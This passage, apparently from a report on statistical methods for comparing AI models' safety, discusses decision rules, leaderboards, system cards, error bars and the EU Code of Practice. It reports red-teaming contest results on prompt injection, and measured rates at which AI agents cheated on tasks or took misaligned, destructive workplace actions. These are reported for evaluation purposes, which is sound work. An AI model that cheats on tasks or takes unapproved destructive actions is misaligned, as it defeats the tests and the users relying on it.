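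The replacement had the bias described at the start of this section, because its attacks came from a competition to break a group of models that included Sonnet 5's predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic therefore warned that the scores of Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 were not directly comparable. It also had Gray Swan run a one-week contest with 11 new scenarios, in which expert attackers targeted old and new models without knowing which was which. Attacks succeeded 1.41% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19% against Sonnet 5. The rate fell from 3.3% to 0.1% in coding, from 0.83% to 0.35% in other tool use, and from 0.45% to 0.07% in computer use.

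This is better evidence of progress than a test built from Sonnet 4.6's failures, because the attackers could look for weaknesses in both models. A range for the difference would have to treat each person's attempts as a group, since someone who finds a good method can use it repeatedly. The contest rules may have made the gap look smaller, because each attacker could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model.

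On plain harmful requests without a system prompt, however, Sonnet 5 gave unsafe responses more often than Sonnet 4.6 (3.35% versus 2.29%), a difference of about 1.1 points with a margin of error of 0.2. With the consumer app's system prompt, Sonnet 5 was safer (0.80% versus 1.71%). The upgrade therefore helps a developer who builds an agent that reads untrusted web pages, but may not help one who offers the model to the public without a system prompt.

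The card has no fixed baseline that continues from one release to the next. In July, Anthropic left Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview out of the table of harmful requests, so readers have to combine two cards to see the longer trend. Anthropic was also still setting up the attack contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

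## Choosing a model when the ranges overlap

Even a well-designed series of tests can leave a comparison unresolved, and a company that needs a model still has to choose one. Model A failed 4 of 500 cases, Model B failed 9 of 500, and Model C failed none of 100. All three ranges overlap, so these results don't settle which model is safest.

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers only partial help. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers almost all agree on discarding any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. They disagree about how to choose among the rest. Five common rules give these results:

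| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance (whole range) | 0.2–2.0% | 0.8–3.4% | 0–3.6% | None eliminated |
| Lowest point estimate | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0% | C |
| Lowest upper limit | 2.0% | 3.4% | 3.6% | A |
| Hurwicz, equal weight on both ends | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% | A |
| Minimax regret (worst regret, in points) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | A |

### Interval dominance

Interval dominance eliminates a model only if its whole range lies above another model's range. A has the lowest upper limit, 2.0%, and no model's lower limit is above that, so all three remain. If the ranges contain the true rates, this rule never eliminates the safest model. The buyer can then choose among the remaining models by price or usefulness.

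The drawback of interval dominance is that it eliminates very few options. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compared several rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads was between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance eliminated one bet. Maximality, which eliminates an option if another is better for every probability in the range, eliminated two. When comparing two models, maximality uses the range for the difference between them. It would therefore eliminate G in favour of F, because the range for their difference excludes zero even though their separate ranges overlap.

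Choosing freely among unresolved options can also go wrong over a series of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets in turn. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but a person who can't compare either bet with refusing it may refuse both. A company could make a similar mistake by switching from T to U and then from U to V. Under Bonferroni's correction, the difference is unresolved at each switch, but V is measurably less safe than T.

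### The lowest point estimate

A buyer who picks the model with the lowest observed failure rate will choose C. This is a good rule when the tests are equally large, even though it ignores the margin of error. Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, discusses trials of two medical treatments with 145 patients per treatment. If doctors always adopt the treatment with the higher observed success rate, they will sometimes pick the worse one, but the average loss in success rate is at most about 1 percentage point, whatever the true rates are. If they keep the old treatment unless the new one is significantly better, the average loss can reach 5 points.

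The second policy does worse because it guards mainly against one kind of mistake. In another of Manski's examples, patients live one year on the existing treatment and either four months or five years on a new one. With a conventional test, there is a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment, which would shorten patients' lives by eight months, and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, which would shorten them by four years. A buyer who insists on a resolved comparison before replacing an old model may likewise be accepting a large risk to avoid a small one.

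These results support choosing A over B, since both were tested on 500 cases. They don't support choosing C, which was tested on only 100. Manski notes that researchers haven't fully worked out the best rule for samples of unequal size.

### The lowest upper limit

C has the highest upper limit of the three, and a buyer who compares upper limits will choose A. Comparing upper limits makes sense when a high failure rate would be disastrous and a slightly lower rate would bring little benefit.

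The classic objection to worst-case reasoning is that it is "ultrapessimistic", as the statistician Leonard Savage called it in 1951. For example, a company might have a model known to fail 5% of the time and want a policy for deciding, after a test, whether to adopt a new one. If the policy could ever lead to adoption, a new model with a true failure rate of 6% could pass the test by luck, which makes the expected failure rate higher than 5%. Never adopting the new model keeps the rate at 5%, so the policy with the best worst case is to keep the old model even if the new one completes a million tests without a failure.

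Buyers who compute a range first and then compare upper limits avoid this result, but only by treating rates outside the range as impossible. Worst-case reasoning about policies has the same flaw when some uncertainty would remain however much data there was, as with identification ranges. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that in such cases it favours the status quo whatever the data show.

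### Hurwicz's weighted average

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for cases where the evidence is too thin to assign probabilities. For failure rates it is

score = w × upper limit + (1 − w) × lower limit

where w is the weight on the worst case and the lowest score wins. A scores 0.2 + 1.8w and C scores 3.6w, so the buyer should choose C if w is below about 0.11 and A if it is higher. B never wins, because both ends of its range are worse than A's.

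The formula makes a buyer's caution explicit. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) also gives a theoretical argument for looking only at the two ends of each range. If preferences are consistent, respect dominance, and don't depend on how the possibilities are labelled or grouped, only the best and worst cases can matter.

That conclusion is hard to accept. Models D and E get the same score because both have a range of 1.5% to 6.5%, although D's evidence points to a rate near 3.4% and E's supports no particular value. The rule can even give two models equal scores when one is clearly safer. If one model fails 1%, 1% and 5% of the time under three possible kinds of attack, and another fails 1%, 5% and 5%, their scores are equal for every w, although the first is much better under the second kind of attack and no worse under the others.

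*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) shows that some such flaw is unavoidable. It proves that no rule for choosing without probabilities can satisfy five plausible conditions at once, including respect for this kind of advantage.

### Minimax regret

Regret is how much higher the chosen model's failure rate is than the best available model's. The worst regret from choosing A is 2.0 percentage points, which occurs if A fails 2.0% of the time and C never fails. The worst regret from choosing C is 3.4 points, which occurs if C fails 3.6% of the time and A only 0.2%. B's worst regret is also 3.4 points, so a buyer who wants to minimize the worst regret would choose A. Unlike choosing the model with the lowest upper limit, this rule takes into account how low the rejected models' failure rates could be, as well as how high the chosen model's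 could be.

But the choice between two models can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose it. If only B and C were available, their worst regrets would be 3.4 and 2.8 points, and the buyer should take C. Adding a model that passed all 10 of its test cases, with a range of 0% to 30.8%, raises C's worst regret to 3.6 points and leaves B's at 3.4, so the buyer should switch to B. A developer could exploit this by entering a barely tested model.

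The choice also depends on the confidence level. With 50% intervals instead of 95%, the worst regrets would be about 1.2 points for A and 0.9 for C, so the rule would select C. Manski considers it an open question how well decisions turn out when people treat confidence intervals as certain to contain the true value, and suggests abandoning the fixed confidence level when making decisions.

A buyer can sometimes reduce the worst regret by splitting requests between two models. If only A and C are available, sending 63% of requests to A and 37% to C lowers the worst regret from 2.0 to about 1.3 points. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when identification ranges are wide enough, infinitely many policies minimise the worst regret, and all of them split or randomise the choice for at least some results. Splitting suits minor failures but is a bad idea when one failure could be catastrophic,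 because an attacker could look for weaknesses in both models.

### The Bayesian reply

For Bayesians, overlapping ranges do not prevent a choice. A buyer who states a prior and a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome would be, can choose the model with the lowest expected loss. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 but later adopted this view. Savage (1972) listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" and gave personal probabilities a central role in statistics.

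If the loss is proportional to the number of failures, only the expected failure rate matters:

| Prior | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0% to 100% | 1.00% | 1.99% | 0.98% | C |
| Jeffreys | 0.90% | 1.90% | 0.50% | C |
| Centred on 3%, worth 100 test cases | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | A |

The last prior might suit a buyer who has seen similar models fail about 3% of the time. The loss function can also change which model is the better choice. With the even prior, C's true failure rate has about an 8% chance of being above 2.5%, compared with 0.5% for A. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid exceeding 2.5% should therefore choose A, even though C's expected rate is slightly lower.

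The dispute is then about which prior to use. A developer may have good reasons to trust its safety training that a regulator doesn't share. Manski points out that Bayesians have never agreed on a default prior, and that the choice affects decisions. Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't settle the dispute, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. A uniform prior over failure rates gives a 90% chance that a model fails more than 10% of the time, while a prior spread evenly over the five orders of magnitude from 0.001% to 100% gives a 20% chance.

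Critics also object that a single prior can imply more knowledge than anyone has, which the philosopher Mark Kaplan called "false precision". *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) describes a related criticism, that Bayesian choice leaves no role for the weight of evidence. Under the even prior, A and C have almost the same expected failure rate, so a buyer who counts only expected failures should be nearly indifferent between them, even though A's test was five times as large.

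The parties don't need to agree on a prior if every prior they consider reasonable leads to the same choice of model. Each reader can check this if developers publish failure counts and test sizes.

### What each rule rewards

A developer who knows that buyers compare point estimates can benefit from running a small test. A model with a true failure rate of 1.8% has a 58% chance of passing all 30 cases in a test, but almost no chance of passing all 500 in a larger one. B's developer could therefore have had a better-than-even chance of a perfect score by testing it on only 30 cases.

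Comparing upper limits removes this incentive, since a model that passes all 30 of its test cases still has an upper limit of 11.6%. But it also favors developers who can pay for more tests. If B's developer ran 50,000 cases and the model kept failing at 1.8%, its upper limit would fall to 1.9% and B would rank ahead of A, even though A's observed failure rate is less than half of B's. A small developer with a safer model might not be able to afford enough tests to compete.

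The best remedy is for an independent evaluator to test every model on the same number of cases, fixed in advance. The model with the fewest failures then has the lowest point estimate, lower limit and upper limit, so every rule that results in a single winner leads to the same choice. Someone still has to pay for the tests, and a fee per model would again be hardest on small developers. A shared fund, or a fee that rises with revenue, would reduce that problem.

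### When to buy more tests

Buyers can also postpone the decision. If C passed another 400 cases without a failure, its upper limit would fall from 3.6% to about 0.7%, and it would beat A under all the rules that pick a winner. With the even prior, C has only about a 20% chance of such a perfect result, but about a 60% chance of finishing with fewer failures in 500 cases than A had.

A buyer who chooses now, using the even prior, can expect a failure rate of 0.98% from C. One who runs the 400 cases first and then takes the better of A and C can expect 0.67%. Testing first would therefore prevent about 310 failures over 100,000 requests like those in the test, or about three over 1,000. The test is worth buying if its cost, including any losses from delay, is less than the cost of the failures it would prevent.

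Whether it makes sense to wait can depend on how much is lost by delaying. *RankCert* (2026), a method that uses simulated students to choose an AI tutor, can decline to choose. Its total loss was lower than that of always picking the top scorer when the penalty for each refusal was 0.01, but higher when the penalty was 0.02.

Choosing between models can require a much smaller test than establishing which one is safer. In Manski's example, 145 patients per treatment were enough to keep the average loss to about 1 percentage point, whereas distinguishing failure rates of 0.8% and 1.8% takes about 2,000 cases per model. But a loss of 1 point could be far too much when the failures are dangerous.

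More cases don't help if the test itself favours the wrong model. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) gives the probability of choosing the worse of two options after m cases as

Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ)

Here Δ is the true difference in risk, b is the test's bias, σ is the variability of a single comparison, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If b is negative and larger in magnitude than Δ, more testing makes the wrong choice more likely. For example, suppose two models have failure rates of about 5% that differ by 1 point, and the test is biased by 1.5 points in favour of the worse one, perhaps because its developer trained it against the test's attackers. The chance of choosing the worse model is about 64% with 500 cases per model, 87% with 5,000 and over 99.9% with 50,000.

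Missing outcomes can also make extra cases useless. Manski describes a problem in which, on average, at least half of the outcomes are unobserved and nothing is known about them. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is then the same with one observation per option as with a million. In that situation, the buyer should spend the money on finding out what happened in the missing cases.

### Fixed limits instead of rankings

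A buyer who needs a model that is safe enough, not necessarily the safest, can check each one against a fixed limit. The buyer then doesn't have to rank the models or correct for comparing every pair, and won't accept an unsafe model just because the others are worse.

But a pass doesn't show how certain the result is. If the upper end of the 95% interval has to be below 4%, A, B and C all pass. Under the even prior, the chance that the true rate exceeds 4% is about 1 in 80,000 for A, 1 in 230 for B and 1 in 60 for C. A buyer who then treats the three as interchangeable discards useful evidence. Fixed limits also give developers little reason to improve a model that already passes.

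Abhishek and colleagues recommend excluding any model whose average harm score over its worst 5% of prompts is above a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 4, five of their 11 models would pass, but Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.87) and Qwen3-235B (3.90) would pass only narrowly. Their formula compares the point estimate with the tolerance, so a model could pass by luck. Requiring the upper limit of the estimate's range to be below the tolerance would be safer.

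A buyer can combine a limit with a ranking rule by first removing the models that fail the limit, then choosing among the rest by expected harm, price or usefulness. If no model passes, the buyer should test further or do without one, since even the safest of them may be too dangerous.

### Severity

All of these rules can select the wrong model if they count every failure equally. Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time. The first gives only rude replies, while 1 in 20 of the second's failures is a usable set of instructions for a weapon. If a buyer considers one such answer as bad as 1,000 rude replies, the expected harm per 10,000 requests is 100 units for the first model and 5,095 for the second:

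expected harm = sum over types of failure of (rate × harm per failure)

A test of 1,000 requests may not reveal the difference, because the second model gives weapon instructions in 0.05% of cases and so has a 61% chance of giving none. Each model's one-sided upper limit for this failure would then be about 0.3%, or up to 30 dangerous answers per 10,000 requests. At 1,000 units each, the possible harm from those answers outweighs the harm from rude replies measured in the test. Evaluators therefore need separate, larger tests for the most severe failures, and buyers should set a separate limit for them instead of relying on an overall rate.

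Average harm scores have the same weakness. Abhishek and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 versus 0.463) but a higher score on its worst 5% of prompts (3.78 versus 3.50), although a gap that small could be due to chance.

Buyers who disagree about how much worse one failure is than another can sometimes still agree on a model. Nitsure and colleagues use a result from finance about the weaker of their two standards, which is based on averages over the worst responses. If one model meets this standard against another, every risk-averse buyer who accepts the underlying scores should prefer it, however strongly that buyer weighs the worst outcomes. If neither model meets it, the choice depends on how much ordinary harm the buyer would accept to avoid a rare disaster.

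## How developers and public leaderboards report comparisons

Buyers can apply these rules only if the publisher of a comparison gives the number of cases, the margins of error and the test conditions. Many publishers give only some of this information.

### Public leaderboards

Artificial Analysis gives each model a single score that combines how often it refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, and the exact weight can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another does both 90% of the time. If refusals count twice as much as answers, the second model leads by 90.0 to 88.7. If they count three times as much, the first leads by 91.0 to 90.0. A margin of error on the score wouldn't show that the ranking depends on the weight, so readers also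 need both rates.

The test conditions also depend on the type of model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where filters may also block requests. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without such filters. This suits its stated aim of simulating a motivated attacker, who can remove the filters from a downloaded model. But a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filters can't tell from the index how that system would compare with a proprietary one. FAR.AI tested the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* under identical conditions, so that comparison doesn't have this problem.

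On its front page, Gray Swan explains next to each test what the percentages measure. Its reward hacking test, for example, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% could mean that it cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

The front page lists these rates without margins of error. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just outside that range, but it has a margin of error too. If both margins were about 3.3 points, the margin on the difference would be about 4.7 points, larger than the 3.9-point gap. A paired comparison across the 25 scenarios might still show a difference between the two models.

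Gray Swan also names GPT-6.1 Terra as the hardest model to break in its November attack competition, with a success rate of 0.3% per attempt. Participants made about 219,000 attempts per model on average, so the textbook margin of error would be only about 0.02 percentage points. But the attempts came from 4,508 people, and only 1,179 of them had any successes, averaging 133 each, so the true margin is probably much wider. Gray Swan could estimate it by resampling people instead of attempts. Keeping the models anonymous was a clear strength of the competition, because participants' opinions of a developer couldn't affect the results.

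### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, from benchmark results to whistleblowing policies, and graded nine companies in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, averaged the grades and published overall scores to two decimal places.

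The Chinese company Z.ai came fifth with 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud came sixth with 0.87. If each score is a plain average of 42 grades (seven experts times six domains), raising one expert's grade for Alibaba Cloud from D to D+ would add about 0.007 to its score, so two such changes would reverse the order. Alibaba Cloud ranks lower although it has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in the sixth.

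The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. It could publish how many experts placed one company above another while still protecting their identities. If we treat the seven as a sample of experts, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.016 for unanimous agreement and 0.125 for a six-to-one split. A panel of this size can therefore show a statistically significant difference between two companies on this test only when all seven agree.

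The index's headline findings include Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so the two editions are fairly comparable, but it added one on major incidents and one on military use. Publishing a second set of scores based only on those 35 would show whether the new indicators affected the order.

In 2025, Future of Life Institute also published a sheet of HELM Safety results for six companies' models, without sample sizes or intervals. GPT-5 averaged 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.97:

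| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | +0.06 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.97 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.97 | +0.012 |

The average difference of 1.2 points is small but probably not noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists 400 items in this collection, so the 6-point difference on that test has a margin of error of about 3 points. The lab also reports 450 items for XSTest, and its *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists 100. If the other two tests have at least 1,000 items each, the margin of error on the average difference is at most about 0.8 points. Rounding in the published scores adds a little more uncertainty.

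The average hides that GPT-5's lead comes entirely from HarmBench, since the differences on the other four tests cancel out. HarmBench also largely determines the order of all six models, whose scores range from 0.40 to 0.98 on it but differ by no more than 0.08 on any other test. HELM Safety sends HarmBench's harmful requests directly, without the 16 attack methods that the original benchmark applies to them. GPT-5's lead therefore shows that it was better at refusing plain harmful requests, but this advantage may not hold under attack. The perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests show even less, since Kaiyom and colleagues included that test as a rough minimum standard for obviously harmful requests.

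### Significance claims in system cards

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has some of the best reporting discussed here. It gives labelled 95% intervals for the fixed jailbreak tests, although OpenAI built those tests to break older models. It also includes a change log, which records that OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after finding a configuration error.

The health results show why it helps to publish more than one version of a score. HealthBench, a test of health conversations, tends to reward longer answers, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5 after it. OpenAI publishes both sets of scores and the formula, so readers can judge the adjustment. But it gives no margins of error for the scores, so readers can't tell whether Astra's adjusted lead of 1.3 points over GPT-5.6 Sol could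 be due to chance.

The card's opening overview uses the word "significantly" five times to describe Astra's advantage over earlier models, without naming a statistical test. In everyday English the word means "by a lot", but in statistics it means only that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

One of the five claims is that Astra is significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions at work. In OpenAI's tests with realistic workplace software, the rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Astra. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs, but another of Sol's rates in the same table is 0.2%, which requires at least 400 runs. If the overall rates are based on at least that many independent runs per model, the margin of error on the 15.4-point difference is about 4 points or less, so the difference is both statistically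 significant and large.

However, those rates come from runs in which the models weren't shown OpenAI's confirmation policy, which sets out when they should ask for the user's approval. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates are 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra, so Sol's rate is less than three times Astra's instead of more than five times. OpenAI also states that showing the policy to the model "reduced this rate further". Astra's rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. An unpaired test would need about 30,000 runs with the policy and 30,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

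OpenAI uses "significant" in its statistical sense. On a test of prompts that combine text and images, it says that Astra generally improved on Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". It doesn't say which statistical test it used or how large a regression the data could rule out. Suppose the rate of unsafe responses had risen from 2.0% to 3.5% on a test of 500 prompts. The 95% interval for the increase would be −0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The increase wouldn't be statistically significant, but the interval would still allow for a new model that fails almost three times as often as the old one.

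OpenAI also applies this standard unevenly. It discounts the regression because it isn't significant, but doesn't say whether the improvements on the same test are significant. A developer should either report intervals for all the changes or describe them all as observed differences.

Replacing the word "significant" with numbers would solve most of these problems. In the invented example, a developer could write that unsafe responses rose by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.5. If the developer had set a non-inferiority margin of 2 points in advance, it would also have to say that the new model had not met that margin. Claims that a new model is "on par" with an old one need a margin too, because they are claims of equivalence.

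Anthropic's recent system cards give ± figures for the rates of unsafe responses to harmful requests. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave its automated safety results only as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers can't calculate either model's failure rate or a range for the difference from these changes.

### Standard errors that look like 95% intervals

Even when a chart has error bars, readers need to know what the bars represent. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) finds that AI developers usually draw bars that extend one standard error on each side. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time and are about half as long as 95% intervals.

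Standard-error bars can mislead readers who take them for 95% intervals. Models A and B had 4 and 9 failures in 500 cases each, so A's bar runs from 0.40% to 1.20% and B's from 1.21% to 2.39%. The difference is not statistically significant, but because the bars don't overlap, these readers will conclude that A is clearly safer. When two standard-error bars of equal length just touch, the p-value is about 0.16.

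Labels for uncertainty figures are often missing or vague. Arawjo notes that Scale AI, a data company, labels its ± figures only as a "range", and that Anthropic has described some error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". It is unclear from that description whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. Anthropic also seems to have resampled the model's answers to each problem but kept the set of problems fixed, which would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The only report Arawjo found that used 95% intervals as error bars came from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities.

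Whether a ± figure is a 95% margin or a standard error can change the conclusion of a comparison. On single harmful requests without a system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 gave unsafe responses 3.35% of the time (± 0.15) and Claude Opus 5 did so 3.66% of the time (± 0.16), a difference of 0.31 percentage points. That difference is larger than its 95% margin if the ± figures are 95% margins (0.22 points), but smaller if they are standard errors (0.43 points). The increase of 1.12 points from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would be larger than its margin in either case.

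Many researchers don't test differences at all. Arawjo cites *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmark papers from leading conferences and found that only 16% ran any statistical tests. The figure covers academic papers about benchmarks of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often developers test the safety comparisons in their system cards.

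### How people read error bars

People can misread error bars even when the bars are correctly labeled. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to adjust an online chart of two averages with error bars. Participants moved one average until they judged the difference to be just statistically significant. The 473 responses showed that many didn't adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals. They tended to leave too much space between confidence intervals and too little between standard-error bars. Many also overlooked whether the averages came from separate groups or from the same people measured twice. The equivalent mistake with AI models is to ignore whether both were tested on the same cases.

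In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about what a 95% confidence interval means. Both groups endorsed more than three on average. One common mistake is to say that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in the interval.

Arawjo argues that the distinction between confidence and probability is largely irrelevant to practical decisions, and with a large test the two kinds of interval are usually almost the same. The mistakes that Belia and colleagues found are more serious for someone choosing an AI model, because a reader who confuses standard errors with 95% intervals may see a difference between models that the data don't support.

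*Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) compares how people interpret different charts of uncertain estimates. On a bar chart with error bars, people tend to consider values inside the bar more likely than values equally far above its top. They also treat values within the error bar as possible and values outside it as ruled out. In experiments, people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, which show the 95% interval in solid colour and fade out beyond it. Violin plots, which are wider where values are more plausible, worked about as well.

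Arawjo proposes a plot for AI test scores that fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and to 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. This would discourage all-or-nothing readings of a single model's score. But readers comparing two models must still judge the overlap by eye, and separate plots can't show the effect of pairing the models' results. A chart of the difference between the models, with its own interval, avoids both problems.

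### From the tracker to the headlines

News reports can introduce new errors. Faisal correctly reports the main cheating rates from Gray Swan's tracker, notes that the confidence intervals are wide and warns that a low score doesn't prove a model is safe. But Faisal also writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, which would be a fifth of one scenario, since there were only 25. Gray Swan's figure is the average share of runs in which the model cheated.

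A second error makes Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL look much worse. Faisal presents 94.3% as the share of 15 attempts that succeeded against the model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story, explains that the figure is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 17% per attempt.

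The headline claim that OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than rivals holds for the most extreme results. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon, in 14.1% of runs compared with 8.0%. Faisal also follows the claim that "the pattern is clear" with a quotation from Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, about wanting reasonable alignment by default. In InternetUA's fuller version, Kolter was talking about what companies need to know before they deploy an open-weight model, which is irrelevant to whether the ranking is reliable.

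Another headline about the same tracker says that open models fared worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). This is true for prompt injection, where the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 94.3% for Nemotron and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, both open models, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. On cheating, however, the two worst models were closed, and the four open ones scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, so a headline about which models are safest should name the benchmark.

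### The case for simple scores

Publishers have good reasons to want a simple result. The Future of Life Institute aims for a format that both specialists and general audiences can use, and Artificial Analysis wants to help decision-makers choose models. According to InternetUA, Kolter hopes the tracker will inspire a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. A company has less reason to compete if its published rank is a range from first to fifth.

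Few people will read a whole system card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long review of OpenAI's card for the newer GPT-6.2 models, deliberately skips material that looks as expected. Readers with less time or expertise depend even more on a summary.

These arguments support a short summary, but not ranking models or companies on differences that could easily be due to chance. A leaderboard can show "joint first" or a rank range next to the score and still be easy to read. The institute's letter grades already produce similar ties, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D−. Competition also works better when companies can tell what to improve, and Alibaba Cloud would learn nothing useful from losing fifth place by 0.01.

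### What a results table could look like

A good results table can still be short. The UK AI Security Institute tested how often five models cheated in simulated hacking exercises, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists the rates and the number of runs. This is enough to calculate approximate ranges, provided that the runs are independent. The test conditions come first:

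| Condition | In this test |
|---|---|
| Task | Find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits |
| What counts as cheating | A shortcut that the rules ban or that goes outside the task's scope |
| Number of runs | 475 per model |
| Comparisons | Unpaired, with Bonferroni's correction for 10 pairs in the rank ranges only |

The results, from the lowest observed rate to the highest, are:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Rate (95% interval) | Difference from Mythos Preview in points (95% interval) | Rank range |
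|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% (5.5–10.6) | – | 1–4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% (6.6–12.0) | +1.3 (−2.3 to +4.8) | 1–5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% (8.7–14.6) | +3.6 (−0.2 to +7.3) | 1–5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% (9.8–16.0) | +4.8 (+1.0 to +8.7) | 1–5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% (11.1–17.6) | +6.3 (+2.4 to +10.3) | 2–5 |

After the correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the 10 pairs is resolved, with Mythos Preview cheating less often than GPT-5.4. The range for the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol excludes zero before the correction but not after it. If the 475 runs include repeats of the same tasks, all the ranges should be wider. The institute could improve the table by publishing the number of separate tasks, each model's reasoning effort, and paired results for each task, which could make the estimated differences more precise.

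The data support a difference between the two developers more strongly than they support the ranking. The two Anthropic models cheated in 80 of 950 runs (8.4%) and the three OpenAI models in 181 of 1,425 (12.7%), a difference of 4.3 percentage points with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.8. This result applies only to these five models, and it would be stronger evidence if someone had planned the comparison before seeing the results.

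## How law and government use comparative safety claims

A comparison with another model can change what a regulator expects of a developer. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for advanced AI, a developer that judges a new model to be as safe as an older one can skip some safety work, including testing by outsiders. Governments also publish comparisons of named models, which ministers and journalists sometimes turn into claims about whole countries.

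### The European rule on similarly safe models

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the rule. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission considers the chapter relevant to only a small number of developers.

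The developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. A model can be the reference for a given risk, such as help with cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For other models, it assumes this only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
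3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if three further conditions hold:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
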